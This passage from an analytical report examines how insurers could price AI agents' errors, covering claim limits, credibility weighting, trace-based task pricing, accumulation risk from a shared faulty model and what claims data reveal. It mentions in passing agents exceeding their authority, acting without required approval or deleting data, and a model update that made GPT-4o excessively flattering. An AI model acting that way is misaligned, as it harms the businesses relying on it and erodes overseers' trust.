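expected payment = $1,000 + ∫ (1,000 / x)^0.8 dx = $5,000 × (L / $1,000)^0.2 − $4,000

The integral runs from $1,000 to L.

| Limit per claim | Losses that reach the limit | Expected payment per claim | Claims needed for a 10% standard error |
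|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 40 | $8,600 | 470 |
| $1 million | 1 in 250 | $15,900 | 2,500 |
| $10 million | 1 in 1,600 | $27,500 | 14,000 |
| None | None | Infinite | No number is enough |

Raising the limit from $1 million to $10 million increases the expected payment by only 73%, but the insurer needs more than five times as many claims to estimate it. A wrong guess about the tail also costs the insurer less under a lower limit. If α is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the expected payment is 2.2 times as high under the $1 million limit and 3.1 times as high under the $10 million limit.

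A deductible is the part of each loss that the client pays first. With a $10,000 deductible, only about one loss in six would lead to a claim, but the insurer's expected cost would fall by just a quarter, because most of the cost comes from large losses.

The policy also has to define what counts as a single claim. Suppose the retailer's agent reads one faulty price list and causes 40 losses of $100,000 each. If the policy treats them as one claim, the insurer pays only the $1 million limit per claim. If it treats them as 40, the insurer pays $4 million, unless the policy also has a yearly limit. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that policies specify what makes several AI losses count as one, such as a shared faulty dataset.

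A limit caps what the insurer pays but doesn't limit the damage an agent can do. If the retailer has $20 million in assets and its agent does $50 million of damage to other companies, the insurer pays $1 million and the retailer can pay at most $20 million before it goes bankrupt. The other companies bear the remaining $29 million, unless the government helps them. The premium is a poor measure of the agent's expected damage because it leaves out losses above the limit, which matter most when the tail is heavy.

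### Credibility when there are few claims

The example so far assumes that the insurer knows the claim rate. For a new kind of agent, it has only a starting estimate and the client's short record. Actuaries combine the two with a credibility weight Z:

estimated rate = Z × client's own rate + (1 − Z) × starting rate

Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the number of tasks the insurer has observed, and K is the number of tasks at which the client's record counts as much as the starting estimate. K is small when clients differ greatly, because each client's record is then more informative.

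Suppose the starting rate is one claim per 100,000 tasks and clients' true rates typically differ from it by about 50%. In the standard version of the model, K is then 400,000 tasks. After the retailer's first 200,000 tasks, Z is one-third.

| Claims in the first year | Client's own rate per 100,000 tasks | Estimated rate | Next year's pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | $21,200 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | $31,800 |
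| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | $47,700 |

After a clean year, the retailer gets a one-third discount, although a price based only on its own record would be zero. But if clients' rates typically differ from the average by 100% instead of 50%, K falls to 100,000 and the discount rises to two-thirds. An insurer normally estimates K by comparing many clients over several years, which it can't do in a new market.

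To set the starting rate, the insurer could follow Perrier's idea of borrowing from similar systems and use the errors of the employees who used to issue the retailer's refunds. As data arrive, it would test whether the assumed type of distribution still fits, and switch to one with a heavier tail if it doesn't. The employees' errors are a reasonable guide to ordinary mistakes, but an employee is unlikely to issue 10,000 wrong refunds in an hour, as an agent could.

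Credibility can also fall when the retailer moves its agent to a new model. The insurer might then count each task done by the old model as half a task, which would cut Z from 33% to 20%. If the retailer changes models every few months, its record may never get much weight.

Claim sizes are harder to estimate than claim rates. An insurer needs about 100 independent claims to estimate the rate with a 10% standard error, but 2,500 to estimate the average payment under a $1 million limit with the same precision. It could therefore adjust a client's price to that client's own claim rate within a few years, but would have to estimate claim sizes from data on a much larger group of clients.

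### Pricing each task from its log

Xu and colleagues propose pricing individual tasks instead of waiting for each client's claims. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, uses each combination of customer, task and trace (the log of what the agent did) as the unit of insurance. The same database command can be harmless on a customer's test copy and ruinous on a bank's live system, so a single price for the agent would be wrong for both.

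Fixed rules score each action in the log on five dimensions. Irreversibility and blast radius are the first two. The others are the agent's uncertainty about the action, the point in the task at which it acts, and attribution, meaning how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss. Irreversibility acts as a gate:

action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four

The default irreversibility score is 0 for reading a file, 0.1 for editing a file that has version history, 0.8 for sending an email, 0.9 for completing a payment, and 1 for deleting something permanently. An insurer can change these defaults, for instance if the customer has good backups.

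The trace's overall risk R is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the worst 20% of actions. An S-shaped curve turns R into a probability of loss:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The method then estimates the size of a loss from the customer's assets and the type of task, applies the deductible and limit, and reduces the result if attribution is weak. The premium is:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + w × CVaR₉₅

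θ is a general loading, and w sets how much the insurer charges for CVaR₉₅, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

In one worked example, a coding agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test and score 0. Editing the program scores 0.081, and changing the live database without a trial run scores 0.621. This gives an R of 0.29 and a 22.1% probability of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and CVaR₉₅ is about $18,327:

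premium = 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 for administration ≈ $12,324

The premium is sensitive to details in these rules. The method averages the worst 20% of actions, which would be two of the ten in the example, but the example uses only the single worst. Averaging the two lowers the probability of loss to about 13%, which is below the 15% threshold at which the example's alarm would stop the agent before it changed the database.

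### What the 72% measures

Xu and colleagues tested the prices on 25,000 simulated tasks. With one flat price, the average error was $17,700 per task, and low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, subsidizing financial customers. Pricing from traces cut the average error to $569. But the simulator had generated each task's action scores from its hidden probability of failure, with a little noise added. The test therefore shows that the method can recover risk information built into the traces, but it doesn't show that real traces contain that information.

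Real traces seem to contain much less information. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the method ranked a failed task above a successful one 63.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For R alone, the figure was 54.8%. This difference is puzzling, because Xu and colleagues say they adjusted only the position and steepness of the S-shaped curve, which can't change how R ranks the logs.

A premium moves a loss from the client to the insurer without reducing it, so Xu and colleagues also used the traces to decide when a person should review an action. Under their rule, a person reviews an action when the expected saving exceeds the reviewer's cost, which they set at $80 for coding and $220 for finance. On 1,000 real coding logs, the rule cut CVaR₉₅ by 72%.

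| Policy | Tasks reviewed | CVaR₉₅ |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Review every dangerous type of action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The logs were real, but the customers, their assets and the dollar losses came from assumed rules. Nobody reviewed the actions as the agents worked. The calculation instead assumes that a review prevents a fixed share of the expected loss, so the 72% partly reflects that assumption. The result is evidence that targeting reviews by cost could work better than reviewing every dangerous-looking command, but it does not establish that any company's losses would fall by 72%.

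An expert check supports the general direction of the rules more than the loss amounts. The expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't confirm the size of the losses and that their prices are not final insurance rates.

In their simulations of an insurer's finances, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of portfolios when the loading w was 0.3, as in the database example. Raising w to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers would buy at that price. Insuring the database task would then cost about $25,200 to cover $29,200 at stake.

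Xu and colleagues also limit their method to agents with a defined role, such as an agent that repairs code with a fixed set of permissions. The more kinds of action an agent can take, the more comparable logs an insurer needs, and a general-purpose agent may never produce enough.

### Using test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose a simpler formula, which uses test results until insurers have enough claims:

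premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The insurer estimates severity from past incidents, including similar mistakes by people, and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent fail badly. It estimates probability from tests that imitate the client's normal work. Exposure is how much the client uses the agent, ideally measured from the model provider's records instead of the client's revenue. The next two terms adjust for the system's safeguards and for the client's industry, since a mistake in banking usually costs more than one in stock control. The last term adds a charge for accumulation risk.

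The main argument for test scores is that they describe the agent the client uses now. Two companies can build agents on the same model with very different safeguards, and an insurer relying on an industry average would charge both the same. Past claims may also come from a model that nobody uses any more. Insurers in other fields already use inspections to set prices. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

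An insurer can't price an agent's errors from its test failure rate alone, because only some failures lead to claims and the test doesn't measure what fraction do. Suppose the retailer's agent fails 2% of test tasks, which implies 4,000 failures in 200,000 real tasks. If one failure in 2,000 leads to a claim, the insurer should expect two claims and charge a pure premium of $31,800. If one in 500 does, it should expect eight claims and charge $127,200.

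No insurer appears to have published evidence that agents with better test scores have fewer or smaller claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that insurers still have to learn which tests best predict losses. Its lead author's employer, which certifies and insures agents, would benefit if other insurers relied on such tests. If test scores don't predict claims, a discount for high scores attracts clients whose agents do well on tests but aren't necessarily safer.

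An insurer could test fairly quickly whether an agent's score predicts the number of claims. Suppose clients whose agents score poorly average two claims a year, and otherwise similar clients whose agents score well average one. With about 23 clients in each group, the insurer would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year, assuming claims are independent. Testing whether high-scoring agents also have smaller claims would take far longer.

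Red teaming is also a weak measure of severity because it doesn't establish a maximum loss. Trout and colleagues argue that it limits the upper end of possible losses, but testers who cause a $1 million loss have shown only that the worst loss is at least that large. A spending limit that the agent can't change is much better evidence of a maximum.

### When every client has the same faulty model

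Pooling 1,000 clients made the insurer's total claims predictable because the claims were independent. They would no longer be independent if an AI model that all the clients use had a fault. Xu and colleagues describe this accumulation risk with a common-shock model, in which one random event changes everyone's losses at once.

Suppose there is a probability q of 1% that in a given year a fault in the shared model costs every client an extra $500,000. For N clients, the variance of the average claim cost per client is:

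variance = σ²/N + q(1 − q) × ($500,000)²

σ is one client's ordinary standard deviation, about $115,000. The first term shrinks as the insurer adds clients. The second doesn't contain N, so it never shrinks.

| Clients | Standard deviation of the average, ordinary claims only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115,000 | $125,000 |
| 100 | $11,500 | $51,100 |
| 10,000 | $1,150 | $49,800 |

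The fault adds only $5,000 to each client's expected yearly cost (1% of $500,000). If an insurer with 10,000 clients added this amount to each premium, it would collect an extra $50 million a year. In the year of the fault, it would face about $5.3 billion in claims. Selling more policies increases premiums and claims in the same proportion, so the insurer would still have a 1% chance each year of being unable to pay.

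Spreading clients across different models reduces the insurer's risk by a limited amount. If clients are split equally among three models with independent faults, the lowest achievable standard deviation falls from about $49,700 to $28,700. The insurer is then about three times as likely to face at least one fault in a given year, but each fault affects a third as many clients.

Ordinary software already produces shared losses of this kind. Henderson and colleagues linked more than 5,000 cyber insurance claims to about 150 events. Their work also shows how hard it is to estimate q for the largest events. They estimated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would occur about once in 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate across resampled data was 621 years.

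Trout and colleagues describe several ways in which agents' losses could accumulate. A change to a model could affect many users at once, as when OpenAI made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025 and withdrew the change a week later. A fault in a widely used application could affect all of its customers, a court ruling could make many companies liable at once, and agents from different companies could set off one another's errors. They think the risk is currently low or manageable, partly because many developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. A backup can replace a model that stops working, but it can't reverse payments that a faulty model has already made.

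For now, they recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. To enforce this exclusion, the insurer has to show that the model, not the client's settings, caused the loss, perhaps by rerunning the request without the client's software. Without detailed logs, the two sides would probably argue about what caused each loss.

The exclusion protects the insurer by leaving clients without cover when many of them suffer losses at once. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own large losses, could restore some of that cover, but a reinsurer has the same problem if the insurers it covers have clients who rely on the same model. Both Xu and colleagues and Trout and colleagues therefore suggest government support for the largest shared losses, which would shift some of those losses to taxpayers.

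## What can insurance claims and premiums reveal about agent risk?

Insurers that cover agents' errors also have records that researchers lack. An insurer knows which clients it covers and checks the size of each loss before paying. How much outsiders could learn from these records depends first on which losses lead to insurance claims.

### The market in late 2026

The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The law firm Fenwick gives two examples: a cyber policy could pay for a data breach that involves an AI system, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy could pay when faulty software makes a company liable. The insurer may then record the claim as an ordinary breach or software error, so a later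 search for AI claims would miss it.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. According to ISO's parent company, Verisk, the broadest one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). General liability policies mostly don't cover purely financial mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier, so these exclusions matter less for agents than they might seem to. Verisk is also considering exclusions specifically for agents.

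Exclusions in management and professional policies could leave more of the losses that agents cause uninsured. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted one for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. The exclusion bars coverage for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of these exclusions in state filings up to July 31, 2026, with 2,369 of them in force, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The records cover several types of policy, although Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the 2,369 as general liability exclusions. A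 filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

A few insurers sell dedicated cover instead. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 14 such products and endorsements. Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018, mainly against drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as real data come to differ from the training data. Its limits go up to $50 million. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market that focuses on invented answers and wider AI liability. The paper relies on public marketing, so its results show what insurers claim to cover, which may differ from what they would pay.

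Two newer companies focus on agents. Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized US businesses will become available on January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. It covers a client's own losses and claims by others when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or leaks data (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It can also cover the usage charges an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, announced $10 million in funding in October (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*). It plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and bear the remaining risk itself (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*).

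### What claims data add

Claims data have three advantages over incident databases. The first is a defined exposure, because an insurer has a list of all its clients and their policy dates, so clients without losses stay in the denominator of the loss rate. But the usual unit of exposure is one policy for one year, and a client may run ten times as many tasks this year as last. Premiums based on use, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends, would also give insurers a count closer to the number of tasks.

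The second advantage of claims is that the loss amounts are verified. Before the insurer pays, an adjuster checks bills, bank records and any money the client has recovered. Crane never published what the PocketOS deletion cost, but he would have had to document it to make a claim.

The client also has a reason to report the loss, because the insurer won't pay otherwise. But a client may not report a small loss if it expects a claim to raise next year's premium.

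Some statistics that sound like claims data lack all three advantages. Verisk found that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 could have had some effect on insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026). Verisk judged this from news reports and did not check whether any insurer had paid. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted 978% more US lawsuits over generative AI in 2025 than in 2021, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Filing a lawsuit does not establish a loss, and the count is not adjusted for companies' increased use of AI.

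### Losses that never reach the claims record

A policy's terms determine which losses an insurer sees. In an invented example, an agent has 1,000 failures under a policy with a $10,000 deductible and a limit of $1 million per claim.

| Cost per failure | Failures | Total loss | Claims | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 900 | $900,000 | 0 | $0 |
| $20,000 | 90 | $1.8 million | 90 | $900,000 |
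| $200,000 | 9 | $1.8 million | 9 | $1.71 million |
| $5 million | 1 | $5 million | 1 | $1 million |
| All | 1,000 | $9.5 million | 100 | $3.61 million |

The payment records include a tenth of the failures. The average payment is $36,100, nearly four times the true mean severity of $9,500, and the payments add up to 38% of the total loss. If the largest failure had cost $50 million instead of $5 million, the true mean would be $54,500, but the insurer would have paid the same amount. An analyst who has only the payments therefore can't tell whether the tail above the limit has thinned or thickened.

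An exclusion removes a whole class of losses from claims data, however large, and it may affect newer agents more than older ones. Some dedicated policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. If clients switch to a new model before updating their policies, the insurer will refuse to cover some of the new model's losses, and the new model will appear safer than the old one.

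The companies that buy insurance also differ from those that don't. Suppose an insurer covers 500 careful companies that average one claim a year and 500 careless ones that average three. If half of the careful companies decide the insurance is overpriced and cancel, the average for the remaining clients rises from 2 claims to about 2.3, although no agent has changed. An insurer can also lower the average by turning careless applicants down. Cowbell asks how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls govern them, so its clients may well be more careful than average.

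Liability claims can also take years to settle. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and a Canadian tribunal didn't rule on the resulting dispute over a few hundred dollars until February 2024. Wrongful death lawsuits usually take much longer. Actuaries estimate the final cost of claims by scaling up early payments according to past patterns. If insurers have typically paid a quarter of the final cost after one year, the actuary multiplies the first year's payments by four. But if insurers pay only 15% of the final cost of agents' errors in the first year, this method underestimates that cost by 40%. An insurer that has never covered agents can't know which pattern applies.

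### When does a lower premium mean a safer agent?

Premiums are available long before the claims have settled, but a fall in premiums does not necessarily mean that agents are doing less damage, because premiums can fall by the same amount for other reasons. The first row of the table shows the hypothetical retailer whose agent has two expected claims a year, with an average payment of $15,900. Each later row changes one thing. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that the insurer pays out in claims, before its own reinsurers repay any of them.

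| Change | Premium | Expected loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $54,500 | 58% |
| Safer agent: claims fall from 2 to 1.7 a year | $46,300 | 58% |
| Narrower cover: the limit per claim falls from $1 million to $530,000 | $46,400 | 58% |
| Competition: expenses and profit fall from 30% to 18% of the price | $46,500 | 68% |
| Cheap reinsurance: the charge for uncertainty falls from 20% to 2% | $46,300 | 69% |

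The premium falls by about 15% in all four cases, and the agent becomes safer in only one. If the loss ratio stays at 58%, expected payments have fallen in proportion to the premium, which helps to rule out competition and cheap reinsurance. But a safer agent and a lower limit produce the same loss ratio, so an analyst needs the policy's wording to tell them apart.

Actual loss ratios also vary by chance. Even if clients' claims were independent, the ratio for an insurer with 1,000 such clients would typically differ from its expected value by about seven points in any year. A rise from 58% to 68% between two years would therefore be only weak evidence of competition.

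Lower premiums are good evidence of safer agents if several insurers charge less per task for the same limit, deductible and exclusions, and their loss ratios don't rise over the following years. Even then, they are evidence only about the losses those policies cover. Outsiders may also have trouble making the comparison. Cowbell, for example, will sell its policy on a non-admitted basis, which generally means that the insurer doesn't need a state's approval for its prices and wording, so those terms are less likely to appear in public filings.

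### The cyber insurance precedent

Cyber insurance has already gone through silent cover, exclusions and large swings in price. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused losses under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's then told insurers to state whether their policies covered such losses. Leung and colleagues date this requirement to 2020 for property treaty business, a kind of reinsurance. Businesses that lost cyber cover under general liability could buy a separate cyber policy. Trades Coverage found no equivalent for contractors who lose AI cover, at least among products approved by state regulators.

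Cyber insurers' loss ratios show how hard it is to infer safety from insurance results. The average for the largest cyber insurers was roughly 45% in 2019, 67% in 2020, 66% in 2021 and 45% in 2022, according to figures compiled by US state regulators. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, was a major cause of the rise. Insurers responded by raising prices steeply, reducing coverage limits and requiring safeguards such as a second login step.

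The fall in the loss ratio doesn't show that those safeguards prevented attacks, though they may have prevented many. If claims had stayed the same, a 49% price rise alone would have lowered the ratio from 67% to 45%. Prices began to fall in 2023 as insurers competed for clients, so that drop doesn't show that clients had become safer either. To separate the effects of safeguards from those of price changes, an analyst would need the number of attacks per client before and after the client adopted each safeguard, on policies with the same terms.

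### Will insurers reduce the risk?

Two legal scholars, Schwarcz and Wolff, argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price policies in ways that push companies to reduce AI safety risks. In a reply on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, Trout argues that insurers could help considerably, but he calls for intervention to make that happen. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a conflict of interest, whereas an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk.

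The strongest precedent for the optimists is US anesthesiology. In the 1970s and 1980s, anesthesiologists faced high malpractice premiums, and their professional society started the Closed Claims Project to study what had gone wrong, using insurers' confidential claims files. The project used the results to recommend safer practices, and insurers gave discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who adopted them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%.

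Better monitoring equipment arrived in the same period, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the project. Its files also lack a count of all the patients who had anesthesia, so the death rates have to come from other data. But the files let researchers see that the injuries behind the claims were becoming less severe. Payments alone would have suggested the opposite, because the average payment per paid claim was rising. Payments also depend on medical costs, lawyers and juries, so a record of agent claims needs to describe the harm as well as the amount paid.

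AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes critics who doubt that this approach can keep up with AI and point out that cyber insurance is still immature after two decades. Trout and colleagues accept that claims history will lag behind new models, but they see an advantage in the pace of change. They estimate that a cycle of developing an agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about 10 years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. This advantage applies to mistakes that appear in a log the same day, but not to liability claims, which may settle after the company has replaced the agent several times.

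Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes the company's approach of basing underwriting on measurements of a model's performance and controls. The company says this rewards prevention, but it sells the policies and offers no claims results as evidence.

Insurers can reveal even less about the most extreme losses. Munich Re's $50 million limit is far below AI developers' potential liabilities, which specialist insurers put at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover virtually no catastrophes above $50 billion. An insurer has little financial reason to study losses it will never pay for, and a client has less reason to prevent losses that would bankrupt it anyway. Insurance could therefore reduce ordinary failures without affecting the worst ones.

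Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government to help build the market for AI insurance so that AI is adopted faster. A larger market could also make more claims data available, but only if insurers share them.

### What insurers would have to publish

Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that combines public incidents with insurers' private records. They also suggest that regulators collect the number of AI policies, the premiums and the loss ratios. Those totals would show how large the market is, but not whether losses were low because agents were safer or because policies covered less. Insurers would have to pool more detailed records to distinguish the two.

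| What to include | Why |
|---|---|
| Every policy, with the number of tasks and the value handled, even if there were no claims | Gives the losses a denominator |
| The agent's model version, permissions and safeguards when the loss happened | Lets analysts compare generations |
| Deductible, limit and exclusions | Shows whether cover became narrower |
| The client's whole loss and a description of the harm | Includes amounts outside the deductible and limit, and harms with no price |
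| Refused claims, with the reason | Keeps excluded losses in view |
| Amounts paid and still expected after one, two and three years | Lets analysts compare claims of the same age |
| A shared code for losses with the same cause | Stops one fault from looking like many independent failures |
| The premium and the cost of reinsurance | Separates changes in price from changes in risk |

The client's whole loss would be the hardest item to get, because the insurer gains nothing by measuring the part above the policy limit, and clients don't report losses below the deductible. The pool would have to pay some clients to keep full records, or audit a sample of them.

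Insurers may resist sharing claims data because a company that keeps its own can price risks that its rivals can't. That advantage should be short-lived with agents, since the data go out of date as fast as the models do. US antitrust law has exceptions that let insurers pool loss data, although Trout and colleagues note that insurers don't always use them. Client confidentiality is a better reason for caution, because a single $40 million loss could identify the company that suffered it. The pool could publish only the number of losses in each broad size range, and let approved researchers see the individual records.

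A single insurer would rarely have enough claims to compare generations of agents. Estimating the retailer's average payment with a 10% standard error takes about 2,500 claims. If each client has two claims a year, the insurer needs 1,250 similar clients using the same generation of agent for a full year, or 3,750 if they replace it after four months.
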